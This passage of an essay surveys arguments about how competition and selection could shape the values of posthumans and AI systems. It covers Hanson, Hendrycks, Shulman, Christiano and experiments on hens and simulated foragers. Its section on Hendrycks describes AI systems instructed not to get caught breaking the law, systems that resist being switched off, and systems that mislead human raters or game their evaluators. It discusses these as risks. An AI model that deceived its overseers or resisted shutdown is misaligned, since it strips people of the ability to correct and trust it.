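Modern life shows little sign of either, since many countries keep policies that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is the tight regulation of nuclear power, which is generally safer than fossil fuels. But he thinks our freedom may be temporary. If there is a limit to how much wealth anyone can extract from fixed resources, population growth could eventually bring incomes back to subsistence. Technology also now changes too quickly for selection to eliminate institutions that suit one period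 badly before the next begins, but selection would have time to do so if change slowed.

### Three ways to avoid it

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. It might form voluntarily or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar leap by a country that already had 15 per cent might enable it to conquer everyone else. But the government would have to last. One that dissolved after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time in which life on Earth could continue.

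*Strong coordination* could achieve the same thing without a central ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves. States find this harder, because a country that gains from a bargain may use its new strength to demand more. Rivals might one day build robots together to enforce their treaties, but Assadi gives a reason for caution. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking code that would cheat a nuclear inspection, and the winner's program could pass off an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead.

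A strong defensive advantage would let groups ignore their competitors, but only while it lasted. The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean could safely go on hunting and gathering, however many farmers lived elsewhere, until better navigation let ships reach them. Distances in space might someday protect whole civilisations in the same way.

These conditions give a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

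P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no estimates of the three probabilities. If, for illustration, they were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the bound would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

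The calculation depends on the premise that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are absent. Someone who thought it only 80 per cent likely would get 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. People who doubt the premise might point to luck, or to the possibility that competition will lead to a future most people would have chosen anyway.

The figure also assumes that humanity survives long enough. To allow for extinction, or for uncontrolled AI systems seizing power first, Assadi multiplies it by one minus the probability of such a catastrophe. Under the original premise, a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe lowers the figure from 15 to 12 per cent.

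The formula is most useful for showing how confident someone must be to dismiss the scenario. Someone who gave each safeguard an 80 per cent chance of existing, given that the earlier ones had failed, would get a bound of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. It is hard to see what could justify such confidence in all three. But the formula does not address whether the resulting future would be bad, and someone who expected competition to produce decent lives could accept 15 per cent without alarm.

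### Hanson's case for letting values change

Robin Hanson is fairly calm about selection shaping our descendants' values. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he predicts that with enough further evolution they will know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants. Evolution gave us a jumble of habits and desires that led to reproduction in past environments. A mind that wanted descendants could work out how to get them in any environment, so Hanson expects selection to favour it.

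He thinks this would happen under almost any social system. If mobs punished people who broke their norms, selection would favour those who pleased mobs. If a government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who gained influence over the government. Similarly, if someone builds a useful bridge and has fewer long-term descendants as a result, she helps people now but makes such acts rarer among later generations.

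The prediction requires selection to continue for long enough without anyone changing what succeeds, and Bostrom's taxes and subsidies are meant to change what succeeds. Hanson himself allows, in *On Evolved Values*, that there may be a stable arrangement in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, though he expects it to be difficult to maintain.

He does not think stopping evolution is worth the drawbacks. A civilisation would need a strong government over all its members to do it, and he fears it would slowly decay while clinging to its old values. He also accepts that his descendants' values will change, as his ancestors' did. He would not think it terrible if they came to communicate by text and mostly lost interest in music. He sees competition as the source of nearly everything good about life so far, and believes that most creatures with brains have had lives worth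 living.

Much of the argument depends on that last belief, which is very hard to check. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, looks at the same history and blames Darwinian competition for all the world's suffering. Even if Hanson is right about the past, the creatures in that history reproduced slowly and had brains shaped by similar needs, so their experience is weak evidence about minds that anyone can copy in seconds and take apart.

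In *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson partly changed his mind and now expects evolved minds to have values closer to ours than he once did. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary who presents the rest of the mind to the world. A press secretary who said her employer cared only about descendants would make few friends. Declaring sacred values that show which allies one supports works better, and different groups would declare different values.

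This is only moderately comforting, because he thinks people declare values largely to impress others. He adds that people can deviate less from the values they profess when others can watch their decisions closely. If members of a society could inspect one another's minds, they might have to be as kind as they claimed to be.

More recently, Hanson has worried about too little selection. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that human progress depends on enough variety and selection among behaviours, and that without them culture can be expected to drift into habits that serve people badly. On this view, our values would still change if competition weakened, but there would be less selection to correct the changes that turned out badly.

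### Hendrycks on selfish machines

Hendrycks draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from similar premises. He applies them to AI systems, which some technologists regard as humanity's rightful heirs, a view that alarms him. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior and that selection may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones.

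His story begins with ordinary business decisions. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The second system has more options and makes more money when those options matter, so other companies copy it. Systems that are hard to switch off also outlast those that are easy to switch off. Devious systems can spread in this way even if no executive wants a world run by them.

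Hendrycks calls behavior "selfish" when it spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. Lions that kill rivals' cubs are selfish in this sense without being wicked. But he uses the word too broadly when he says an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. A system could spread because it was obedient and useful, and put people out of work, without tending to deceive or dominate anyone.

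He considers whether the forces that made humans cooperative might also restrain machines. Animals repay favours, but we would have little to offer machines far more capable than us. Relatives help one another, but machines would be much more closely related to each other than to us. Better reasoning might not make AI systems kind, for the same reasons it might not make posthumans kind. He adds that even a true morality could turn out badly for humans. He therefore expects cooperation among machines to do little for people.

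In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer that evolution guided by intelligent planners resembles domestication much more than natural selection in the wild. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry gives the example of dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. He argues that developers could select AI systems for helpfulness and non-aggression in the same way, even under fierce commercial competition, because customers would want those traits.

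The comparison with breeding works as long as people decide which systems to copy and can tell how those systems really behave. Hendrycks questions the second condition, because people can select only for what they observe, and a system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is. He notes that human raters can reward an AI for telling them what they want to hear. A dog can also mislead people by begging for food it doesn't need, but it cannot work out what its breeder is testing for, as an AI might.

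Boudry and Friederich agree that selection could make superintelligent systems selfish if such systems went "feral", reproducing on their own and competing without human control. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people will keep control of how these systems reproduce, which depends on politics and engineering as much as on evolutionary theory.

Neither side has changed its position much. Hendrycks (2024), in course slides with the same title as his paper, states that advanced AIs "will be selfish", but his supporting premise is still only that natural selection "may be" a dominant force, which is too weak to support that conclusion. Boudry returned to the subject in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he also discusses a separate argument for fearing AI, that almost any goal gives a capable mind reason to seek power. He thinks this argument relies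 on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

### How far fitness and goodness come apart

Fitness and goodness are different properties. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but as Bostrom says, nobody would call that a good result. Fitness and goodness could still go together fairly often, and competition has already helped produce many good things.

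How much the gap matters depends partly on what the future is compared with. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, coined the term "value erosion" for a gradual, lasting loss of much of what matters, caused by competition. Assadi explains that a future would count if it were drastically worse than it could have been, even if it still had some value. Since the best possible future might be many times better than a merely good one, most of the potential value could be lost even if fitness and goodness were loosely connected. By that standard, Hanson's future could be a catastrophe even if its people were glad to be alive. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

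Fair dealing between equals and compassion for outsiders are both human ideals, but only fair dealing reliably benefits the person who practises it. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep helping those who can help them in return, perhaps more than they do now, because cooperation benefits them. He is much less sure about compassion for the powerless, such as animals, and thinks it would probably fade if competition pushed everyone back to subsistence.

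The kind of selection pressure also matters. Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation removed agents who received too little, and this usually favoured ordinary kindness over a shared taste for harm. But Bostrom's scenarios are so bleak because the most successful agents multiply without limit, which the simulation did not allow. A population that only has to avoid ruin can keep many generous habits that it would lose if its members had to compete for every resource. Tomasik also takes seriously the possibility that altruists who plan far ahead would compete as hard as anyone and use their gains to help others later.

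Ending the competition would not guarantee a good result either. Tomasik is more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition, but he points out that a unified civilisation might run detailed simulations of evolving animals, reproducing their misery on an enormous scale. Its minds might still suffer because suffering helps them learn.

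## Cooperation within groups and hostility between them

Competition can favour selfishness and cooperation at the same time, because a selfish member often does better than the rest of its group, but a group full of selfish members does worse than its rivals. Whether competition would give posthumans a bad character therefore depends on whether individuals or groups compete, and on how each group treats outsiders.

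### Breeding gentler hens

A farmer who wants more eggs might breed from the hens that lay the most. But in a crowded cage, a hen can lay well by pecking her neighbours and keeping them away from the feed. If her daughters inherit the habit, the farmer will end up with cages full of aggressive hens.

Suppose, as an invented example, that nine hens share a cage. A peaceful hen lays 200 eggs a year, minus 15 for every bully in the cage. A bully lays 220, minus 15 for every other bully. In any mixed cage, each bully lays 35 more eggs than each peaceful hen, but hens in an all-peaceful cage lay 200 eggs each, compared with 100 each in a cage of bullies. A farmer who selects the most productive hen from a mixed cage will therefore get a bully, whereas selecting the most productive cage as a whole would favor peaceful hens.

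Peaceful hens could even spread without a farmer's help, as long as they mostly lived together. The table shows two cages with different mixtures.

| Cage | Peaceful hens | Bullies | Eggs from peaceful hens | Eggs from bullies | Peaceful share of eggs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 8 | 1 | 1,480 | 220 | 87% |
| Second | 1 | 8 | 80 | 920 | 8% |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 1,560 | 1,140 | 58% |

Peaceful hens began as 89 per cent of the first cage and 11 per cent of the second, and their share fell in both. But if every chick inherits its mother's temperament, peaceful hens rise from 50 to 58 per cent of the whole population, because the mostly peaceful cage produces far more eggs. If both cages had started with the same mixture, the bullies' share of the whole population would have risen.

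*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment in which the geneticist William Muir caged the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent, and annual egg production per hen originally housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Average survival over the year doubled, from 169 to 348 days, while the rate at which living hens laid improved by about a third.

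Muir also kept a line of unselected hens in individual cages, where no neighbour could peck them, and 9.1 per cent of them died in a year. By the sixth generation, his selected hens died at about the same rate in group cages.

The 1996 experiment had no line bred from the best individual layers, so it cannot show that selecting individuals makes hens vicious. People sometimes retell it as though it had such a line, whose hens turned murderous. Other experiments come closer to comparing the two kinds of selection. According to a review, *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, selecting groups of flour beetles raised or lowered the size of their populations, but selecting individual beetles did not work. Leaf area in a small plant, *Arabidopsis*, likewise responded only to group selection. In 2005, Muir reported that quail selected by a standard method that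 ignored their effects on cage mates got no heavier over the generations and died more often.

The benefit depends heavily on whether group members are related. Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, used a mixture of individual and group selection on quail, some living with relatives and some with random companions. Weight increased about ten times as fast in the groups of relatives. A gentle bird living with relatives mostly helps other gentle birds, but among random companions it helps birds whether or not they are gentle.

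### Altruism and war in a simulation

A breeder removed the violent families from Muir's hens, but nobody does this for wild animals. Before the mid-1960s, biologists often explained animal behavior by the "good of the group", according to *Ronald Fisher and group selection*, but later theorists preferred explanations based on genes. The usual objection to group selection is that selfish members spread within each group faster than generous groups can replace selfish ones. For group selection to overcome this, something would have to destroy selfish groups quite often, and Darwin thought war might do so.

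In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modeled this idea with a computer simulation of 20 groups of foragers, each with 26 adults. Every forager is either altruistic or not, and either parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders, or tolerant, which gives four types.

| Type | Helps its own group | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights |
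|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial non-altruist | No | No | No |
| Tolerant non-altruist | No | Yes | No |

An altruist gives something up to produce a benefit the whole group shares. If the altruist gives up 1 unit to produce 2, each of the 26 members receives about 0.08, so the altruist loses 0.92 while the group as a whole gains. Parochial foragers also lose, because they miss the benefits of trading with neighbours. Selection within a group therefore favours tolerant non-altruists, who benefit from both altruists' help and trade.

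In every generation, each group meets another. The probability that the meeting is peaceful is the tolerant share of one group multiplied by that of the other. If 40 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other are tolerant, the chance of peace is 28 per cent and the chance of hostility is 72 per cent. Hostility turns into war only when one side has a clear advantage, because evenly matched groups avoid damaging fights. The probability that hostility turns into war is the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. If those shares were 50 and 20 per cent, it would be 30 per cent, and the overall chance of war would be about 22 per cent.

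In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, it also kills a fraction of the surviving losers equal to 2.5 times the difference in shares, or three-quarters of them in this example. The winners' children then settle the empty land. Even allowing for the greater risk of defeat, a parochial altruist would expect more descendants if it stopped fighting, so fighting is a sacrifice.

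Over very long runs, the simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the first, nearly everyone was a parochial altruist, and wars killed 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation. Choi and Bowles cite archaeological and ethnographic evidence that war killed more than three times that proportion of early humans, so the model's death rate is not implausibly high. In the second state, nearly everyone was a tolerant non-altruist and hostility was rare. Chance occasionally moved the population abruptly from one state to the other.

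In simulated competition between groups, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could survive without the other. Altruists who were friendly to everyone lost out to selfish neighbours in peacetime and did not fight in wartime. The population was either selfish and peaceful or generous and warlike, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that competition will produce universal kindness. Sandberg and Fabiano got a more encouraging result from a simulation without rival groups.

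The pessimistic result comes partly from how Choi and Bowles set up their model. It has no type that welcomes outsiders but fights if they invade, although many people seem to be like that. It also has no alliances, laws or punishment of selfish members. Parochial altruists became less common when groups were larger or when more people moved between them. The simulated groups had only 26 foragers each, so the result may not apply to a society of millions with constant migration.

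### People who have lived through war

War could link generosity with hostility through selection over thousands of years, but it might also change people within their own lifetimes. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), the economist Michal Bauer and colleagues reviewed nearly 20 studies, with data from more than 40 countries. People who had been more exposed to wartime violence were generally more active in their communities afterwards and more generous in experiments. In Burundi, for example, Maarten Voors and colleagues found that people who had experienced more violence behaved more altruistically towards their neighbours.

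The generosity may extend only to members of one's own group. Bauer and other colleagues reported in 2014 on experiments in Georgia, after its war with Russia, and in Sierra Leone, after its civil war. Participants chose how to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Those who had experienced more of the war between the ages of about 7 and 20 were more willing to share equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. The 2016 review reports only "some indication" that war particularly strengthens loyalty to insiders.

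There are exceptions even within communities. Alessandra Cassar, Pauline Grosjean and Sam Whitt found that exposure to the civil war in Tajikistan reduced trust between people living in the same area. Neighbours had sometimes fought on opposite sides, so living nearby did not make them one group.

These researchers could not randomly assign who suffered violence, and they could study only survivors. To try to address the first problem, they compared people from similar places, often the same village. Their findings fit the combination that Choi and Bowles describe but cannot show that it evolved genetically. The findings suggest that a threat can make people kinder within their group without making them kinder in general. Posthumans with a similar psychology could be devoted friends and citizens but might show very little of that devotion to outsiders.

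### Copied minds that would die for one another

Muir's quail did best among relatives, and copies of one mind would be closer than any relatives. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of uploads whose members were willing to die for the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, a term biologists use for colonies of ants and bees.

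An employer could save a copy of an uploaded translator after a good night's sleep, when she works best. It could then run that copy whenever a short job came in and delete it an hour later, so every job would start with an equally fresh translator. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity several times for quick tasks, since humans tire, get bored and need sleep. But an upload who cared about her own survival would want to escape, whereas one who cared about the whole group of copies would accept deletion.

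Willing copies could also improve faster. A superorganism could teach thousands of copies in different ways, test them, base the next generation on the best and delete the others. It could also try changes to their software, though most would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Because it could test the copies' loyalties exhaustively and replace them before experience changed their values, they could trust one another without courts or contracts.

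Shulman does not think such willingness would be hard to find. Some people care more that someone with their memories and character survives than that a particular body does. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy made the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might die for a cause, as soldiers already do, if copies of them could carry on their projects.

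Even a selfish founder would have a reason to produce unselfish copies. If she made two copies and cared equally about both, she would want each to care about the other as much as about itself. Once there were enough copies to push wages down to the cost of running a mind, a small advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. A country could forbid superorganisms, but it might then fall behind countries that allowed them.

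Shulman gives the example of a war between two powers that can destroy each other. A power that struck first would wipe out its enemy but lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would find that prospect appalling, but a superorganism might see it as little different from its daily deletions, because it could replace its losses. If its population doubled every few weeks, it would need between three and four doublings to recover, so the threat of retaliation would hardly deter it.

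This example assumes that the survivors could rebuild quickly. Retaliation that destroyed 90 per cent of the inhabitants would presumably destroy many of their computers and power stations too, and a third power might attack while the survivors were weak. A superorganism would also need a reason to strike. Shulman defines superorganisms by their members' willingness to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and those aims could be kind. So his argument gives good reason to expect extreme loyalty, but hostility would depend on what the group wanted and how much it feared its rivals.

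The same loyalty might help rivals make peace. Much of the security dilemma arises because governments find it hard to verify one another's promises. Shulman suggests that two superorganisms could send out joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. Each inspector could warn the world about cheating, but only through short public messages. Returning the inspectors to earlier saved states would erase any military secrets they had learned, so a government could let foreign inspectors look almost anywhere. This would require software that neither side could secretly alter, which may be the hardest part.

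The superorganisms Shulman describes would be selfless in a way few humans are, but they would have no pity for their own failed experiments and perhaps none for other people's children. Because superorganisms could preserve their founders' values, Shulman hopes that people will choose the first uploads carefully for benevolence.

### Whether competition produces values we would recognise

Hanson sees hidden rivalry behind much of human morality. In his account, early foragers developed norms that required people to share and help, and forbade them to boast, threaten or form factions. These norms made larger groups possible by suppressing violence. But he thinks the foragers who gained most pretended to serve the whole group while quietly plotting with allies, and that the need to do this well was a major reason humans became so clever.

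Hanson extends the pattern to later history. War was the strongest influence on the culture of farming societies, and religions and norms came to support it. Capitalism took its place in the industrial era, and norms changed to allow money a larger role. Hanson puts "good" and "evil" in quotation marks because he is describing what societies praise and condemn, and he does not always agree with them. He would welcome a future in which capitalism reshaped our norms again. He thinks things we value, such as open inquiry, can last only as part of a culture that competes well.

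Psychopaths are a small minority, though they ought to be common if evil is so advantageous. Hanson's account suggests a partial explanation. A successful plotter needs allies and would soon lose them by betraying them, so he may have to be loyal to his friends and even fairly honest with them. Hanson's history is very broad, though, and he does not measure how strongly war, trade or politics selected for any trait. A historian could give much the same account with cooperation as the main factor.

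In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, the AI researcher considers a future in which trillions of AI systems compete and none of them rules. He answers the fear that only identical fitness-maximisers would survive by pointing out that plankton are still enormously varied after competing fiercely for a very long time. When one species becomes dominant, others gain by specialising against it.

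He argues that human values also came out of fierce competition. Affection helps us find partners who will support us in hard times, while curiosity and play help us learn. Anger makes us punish cheats, and even envy may discourage anyone from becoming too powerful. Societies then turned these drives into ideals such as honour and justice, which children can learn. Competing AI systems would face similar problems and might arrive at similar values.

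Millidge gives conditions for this to happen. No agent can be strong enough to ignore all the others combined, though it may be stronger than any one of them. The agents must have something to gain from cooperating, be able to communicate, and remember who cheated. Their computing power must also be limited. People follow a rule such as "do not steal" partly because they cannot calculate the consequences of every theft, and a mind that could might not need the rule.

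AI systems may not meet these conditions for long. If they could read one another's thoughts, they might cooperate extremely well without needing the values that humans use to restrain cheats. Millidge points out that empires stay limited in size partly because a pharaoh has to trust generals who might want his throne, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself. AIs could also merge. Millidge imagines many minds joining into a "super-mind" and compares a member that starts reproducing for its own benefit to a cancer. Such a member would harm the super-mind much as the bully harmed the other hens in its cage.

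Several commenters on the published talk thought he had confused two kinds of friendship. One distinguished valuing a friend for her own sake from being friendly because it is useful. The two may look identical for years, but only the first gives anyone a reason to stay if the friend loses her money, health and influence. A clever agent could discover that friendly behavior is useful and drop it as soon as it stopped being so.

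Evolution gave humans genuine attachment, which is the best evidence for Millidge's view. Our ancestors could not calculate the value of every friendship, so genuine attachment worked better. But his condition about computing power suggests that this may not apply to much more capable minds. Genuine attachment might still be an advantage if others could inspect a mind and refused to deal with those that only calculated the value of a friendship.

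Another commenter compared Millidge's AI systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but are not loved for their own sake, and said that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Others doubted that the cooperation would extend to humans, and one pointed to how humans have treated other animals despite cooperating so well with each other. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded that competition does not systematically produce goodness and that a cooperative future need not involve humans.

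### More than one posthuman species

Posthumans might not form a single group. The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi argued in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) for a treaty banning inheritable alterations to humans. They expected a new species to regard ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans, fearing this, might try to kill the posthumans first. Because of this "predictable potential for genocide", the lawyers called species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

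Bostrom replied in his essay on posthuman dignity that some groups of humans have always been at risk from others. Modern societies protect them with laws and institutions, which work even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. He also doubted that there would be two separate camps. People would probably choose many different enhancements, so the enhanced and the unenhanced would overlap, and no obvious division would separate them into opposing sides.

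Bostrom's stronger point is the overlap between enhanced and unenhanced people, at least for the early stages of enhancement. A person with an altered immune system and an ordinary brain would have little reason to join a war against the unenhanced. His trust in institutions is less comforting, because governments organised the worst genocides of the twentieth century. Those genocides also took place without any difference of species between killers and victims. The Hutu extremists who murdered Tutsis in Rwanda in 1994 shared a language and a religion with their victims, and identity cards helped them tell Tutsis from Hutus.

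Distance could create the separate camps that Bostrom doubts will form. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney warns that settlers on other planets might evolve into posthumans who have little in common with us and might even wipe us out. Long before that, colonies could fight over resources or push an asteroid towards an enemy's planet. A world government with no outside enemies would not need to prepare for war, but Deudney fears that having to prepare for war with other worlds could turn it into a tyranny. He wants humanity to put off settling space for at least several centuries.

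The planetary scientist Ian Crawford agrees that unregulated settlement would be dangerous, and that a hostile act is more likely than nature to send a civilisation-destroying asteroid at Earth in the next few centuries. But he thinks that humanity might lose its only chance to settle the solar system if it delays for long. He proposes developing a federal world government at the same time as the first colonies, so that they could belong to it from the start. He notes that Hawaii is a long way from Washington but is governed under the same constitution. Messages can cross the whole solar system in less time than they took to cross the United States in 1787.

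A message can travel from Earth to Mars in under half an hour, but a ship takes months, so a federation could easily debate with its colonies and still struggle to enforce its decisions there. Hawaii's residents are ordinary Americans who can move to California, whereas settlers whose bodies had adapted to Martian gravity might be unable even to visit Earth. In Choi and Bowles's model, less movement between groups made parochial altruists more common. Crawford's federation would have to maintain travel and trade between its worlds as well as communication.

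In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres extended the worry to the whole galaxy. Torres expects settlers to split into many species with their own politics, religions and perhaps kinds of emotion. The argument draws on Thomas Hobbes, who held that people without a common ruler live in constant fear of one another. Torres argues that no ruler could govern across interstellar distances, so these civilisations would live in permanent anxiety when they were not fighting. Torres concludes that settling space would probably cause immense suffering.

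Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "deeply flawed". As in his earlier work, he thinks that minds without biology would lose the aggression that biology gave them. He also questions whether anyone could fight such wars. Torres mentions weapons that could destroy galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take more energy than 3,000 suns would release if their entire mass were converted into energy. The scattering would also take at least ten million years, which would give the enemy plenty of time to prepare.

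Smaller wars would hardly be worth the journey. After a very long trip, an invading fleet would face defenders with the resources of a whole planetary system. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the invaders had come to take, and billions of other stars would be undefended. Fanatics might still want to spread a creed, but Ćirković expects them to broadcast it, which would take far fewer resources than a crusade.

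These points are persuasive about wars of plunder between stars, but less so about wars of fear, because a civilisation that only wants to remove a threat does not mind leaving its target in ruins. They also do not address Deudney's concern about colonies close enough to hit one another with asteroids. Ćirković thinks it naive to suggest that a colony on Mars would be more likely to lead to a new species and deadly conflict than events on Earth.

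He adds that posthumans would become very diverse even if they all stayed on Earth, where enemies could easily reach each other. Anyone who feared diversity enough to forbid space settlement would therefore have to suppress it on Earth too, presumably by force. He points out that attempts to impose uniformity led to many of history's worst crimes, including the wars of religion and Stalin's purges. But the people who made those attempts were reacting to diversity they could not tolerate, so the danger is greatest when different groups live within reach of one another and at least one demands conformity.

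Two parts of Ćirković's case against Torres are also in tension. He expects posthumans to leave natural selection behind, yet he argues that we need not fear a galaxy full of bizarre values, because some values would spread much better than others. A civilisation devoted to building spaceships, he writes, would easily defeat one devoted to paperclips and would fill the universe with its own values. This process is also a form of selection, and it would favour whichever civilisation was best at expanding, whether or not it was kind.

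## Whether agents with good values can keep up

The main reply to the claim that selection must favour ruthless values is that selection acts on what agents do. A patient agent with good values can do whatever a ruthless one does, then use the resources it gains differently once the contest is over. For example, a civilisation devoted to good lives could build spaceships as eagerly as one devoted to conquest, if it saw that it would need them.

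### The price of spending early

Suppose two groups begin with equal wealth. The first reinvests everything and grows by 3 per cent a year. The second spends a tenth of its growth on things it values, such as music, holidays and care for the sick, so it grows by 2.7 per cent. After *t* years, the first group is (1.03/1.027)^*t* times as rich as the second. The table shows how long that ratio takes to reach ten.

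| Share of growth the second group spends | Its annual growth | Years until the first group is ten times richer |
|---|---:|---:|
| A tenth | 2.7% | about 790 |
| A hundredth | 2.97% | about 7,900 |
| Nothing until the contest ends | 3% | never |

Hanson accepts that people may prefer to spend, but in *On Evolved Values* he says they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behavior. A group can avoid this decline by postponing all its spending, as the last row of the table shows.

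People who live during the centuries of saving never get the music or the holidays. A group that values good lives whenever they occur might accept this, since its eventual fortune would fund vastly more of them. That reasoning doesn't work for a group that cares about the particular people now alive. Saving also works only if the contest eventually ends. If a rival never stops reinvesting, the group that saved will fall behind once it starts spending, so by then it needs either a limit on everyone's growth or secure ownership of its wealth.

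### Kind colonists

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Shulman finds such a limit in space. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could put off creating these people until they had reached the most distant galaxies available.

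The fastest colonists would probably be probes that build copies of themselves wherever they land. Each would need an AI system and a huge store of technical and astronomical data. Instructions to create happy lives at the end might add only a billionth to that store. Since engines, fuel and shielding would weigh far more than the data, Shulman suggests that the instructions might slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians, whose probes carry these instructions, would be a hundredth of a light year behind. At close to the speed of light, that is a delay of about four days, and a single meteorite strike could delay them longer.

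The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, so probes could only ever reach those within a few billion light years. The race would end long before a penalty of a trillionth made any difference. In an endless universe, even this penalty would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones and take everything beyond them. Shulman also expects error correction to keep the probes' goals intact.

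Waste is a bigger problem. Locusts might dismantle whole solar systems to gain a tiny amount of speed. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would do the same at first, if it helped them reach more galaxies, and would stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out. He says an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe the Eudaimonians had to themselves. But matching the Locusts' speed would not guarantee anything close to that. If both sides had to burn 90 per cent of everything they passed through, the Eudaimonians would end up with half the territory but only 5 per cent of the original resources.

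Hanson broadly agreed in a comment on the post, but said that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader doubted that anyone would pay for probes that created happiness for strangers and brought their makers nothing. Shulman answered that the first launches would take an enormous public effort, and that replication for its own sake would give people little reason to support one.

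### Whether selection rewards patience

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues more generally that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, whether they want to fill the universe with happy people or with copies of themselves. He concludes that evolution does not favour self-interest as such.

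History seems to contradict him, and he offers two explanations. The first is that animals mostly follow evolved drives and do not plan backwards from distant goals. Organisations are similar. Those that love growth expand readily, but others find it hard to expand for strategic reasons without compromising their values. The second is that people cannot copy their values exactly. Children form their own, and a foundation that grows by hiring gradually takes on the values of the people it can hire. Successors who planned far ahead and passed on their values intact would escape both limitations.

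Christiano thinks selection among such successors would favour patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, and people who care about the next century may have more children or put more effort into lasting institutions. People's wishes about their own near future would gradually lose influence. He is fairly hopeful about the wishes that remain, partly because people tend to be more public-spirited when they think about the far future. He guesses that a future shaped by a successful bargain among humanity's long-term preferences would be perhaps ten times worse, by his own standards, than one built to his values, but probably not a thousand times.

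But Tomasik points out that an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason to plan ahead as any altruist. He also doubts that thinking a million years ahead gives much advantage over corporations and rich people who plan shrewdly for the near term. He expects strategic altruists to remain a minority, and selection to weed out many of the emotions behind today's altruism. These altruists might therefore keep their aims but lose much of the warmth that gave rise to them.

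Fanatics can also care intensely about the distant future. *Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of Christiano's argument, includes a model in which altruists start as 1 per cent of the population and a fanatical group as 0.2 per cent. The altruists spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics at 1.8 and everyone else at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20 per cent, then shrinks as the fanatics overtake them. These rates are invented, and the critique accepts that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever. A more damaging objection is that thoughtful altruists may hesitate to take drastic steps because they know how badly these could turn out, while a politician who thinks only about the next election has no such worry and may still change the world for centuries.

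Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, questioned whether humanity would ever have such patient successors. Dai thought we would have to build them before much more evolution occurred, and give them the altruism we still have. Even then, they might be too inefficient to survive among other kinds of minds. Christiano conceded that he had not dealt with the transition. He thought we would more likely than not manage it, but he was not 90 per cent confident.

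### Stealing a rival's strategy

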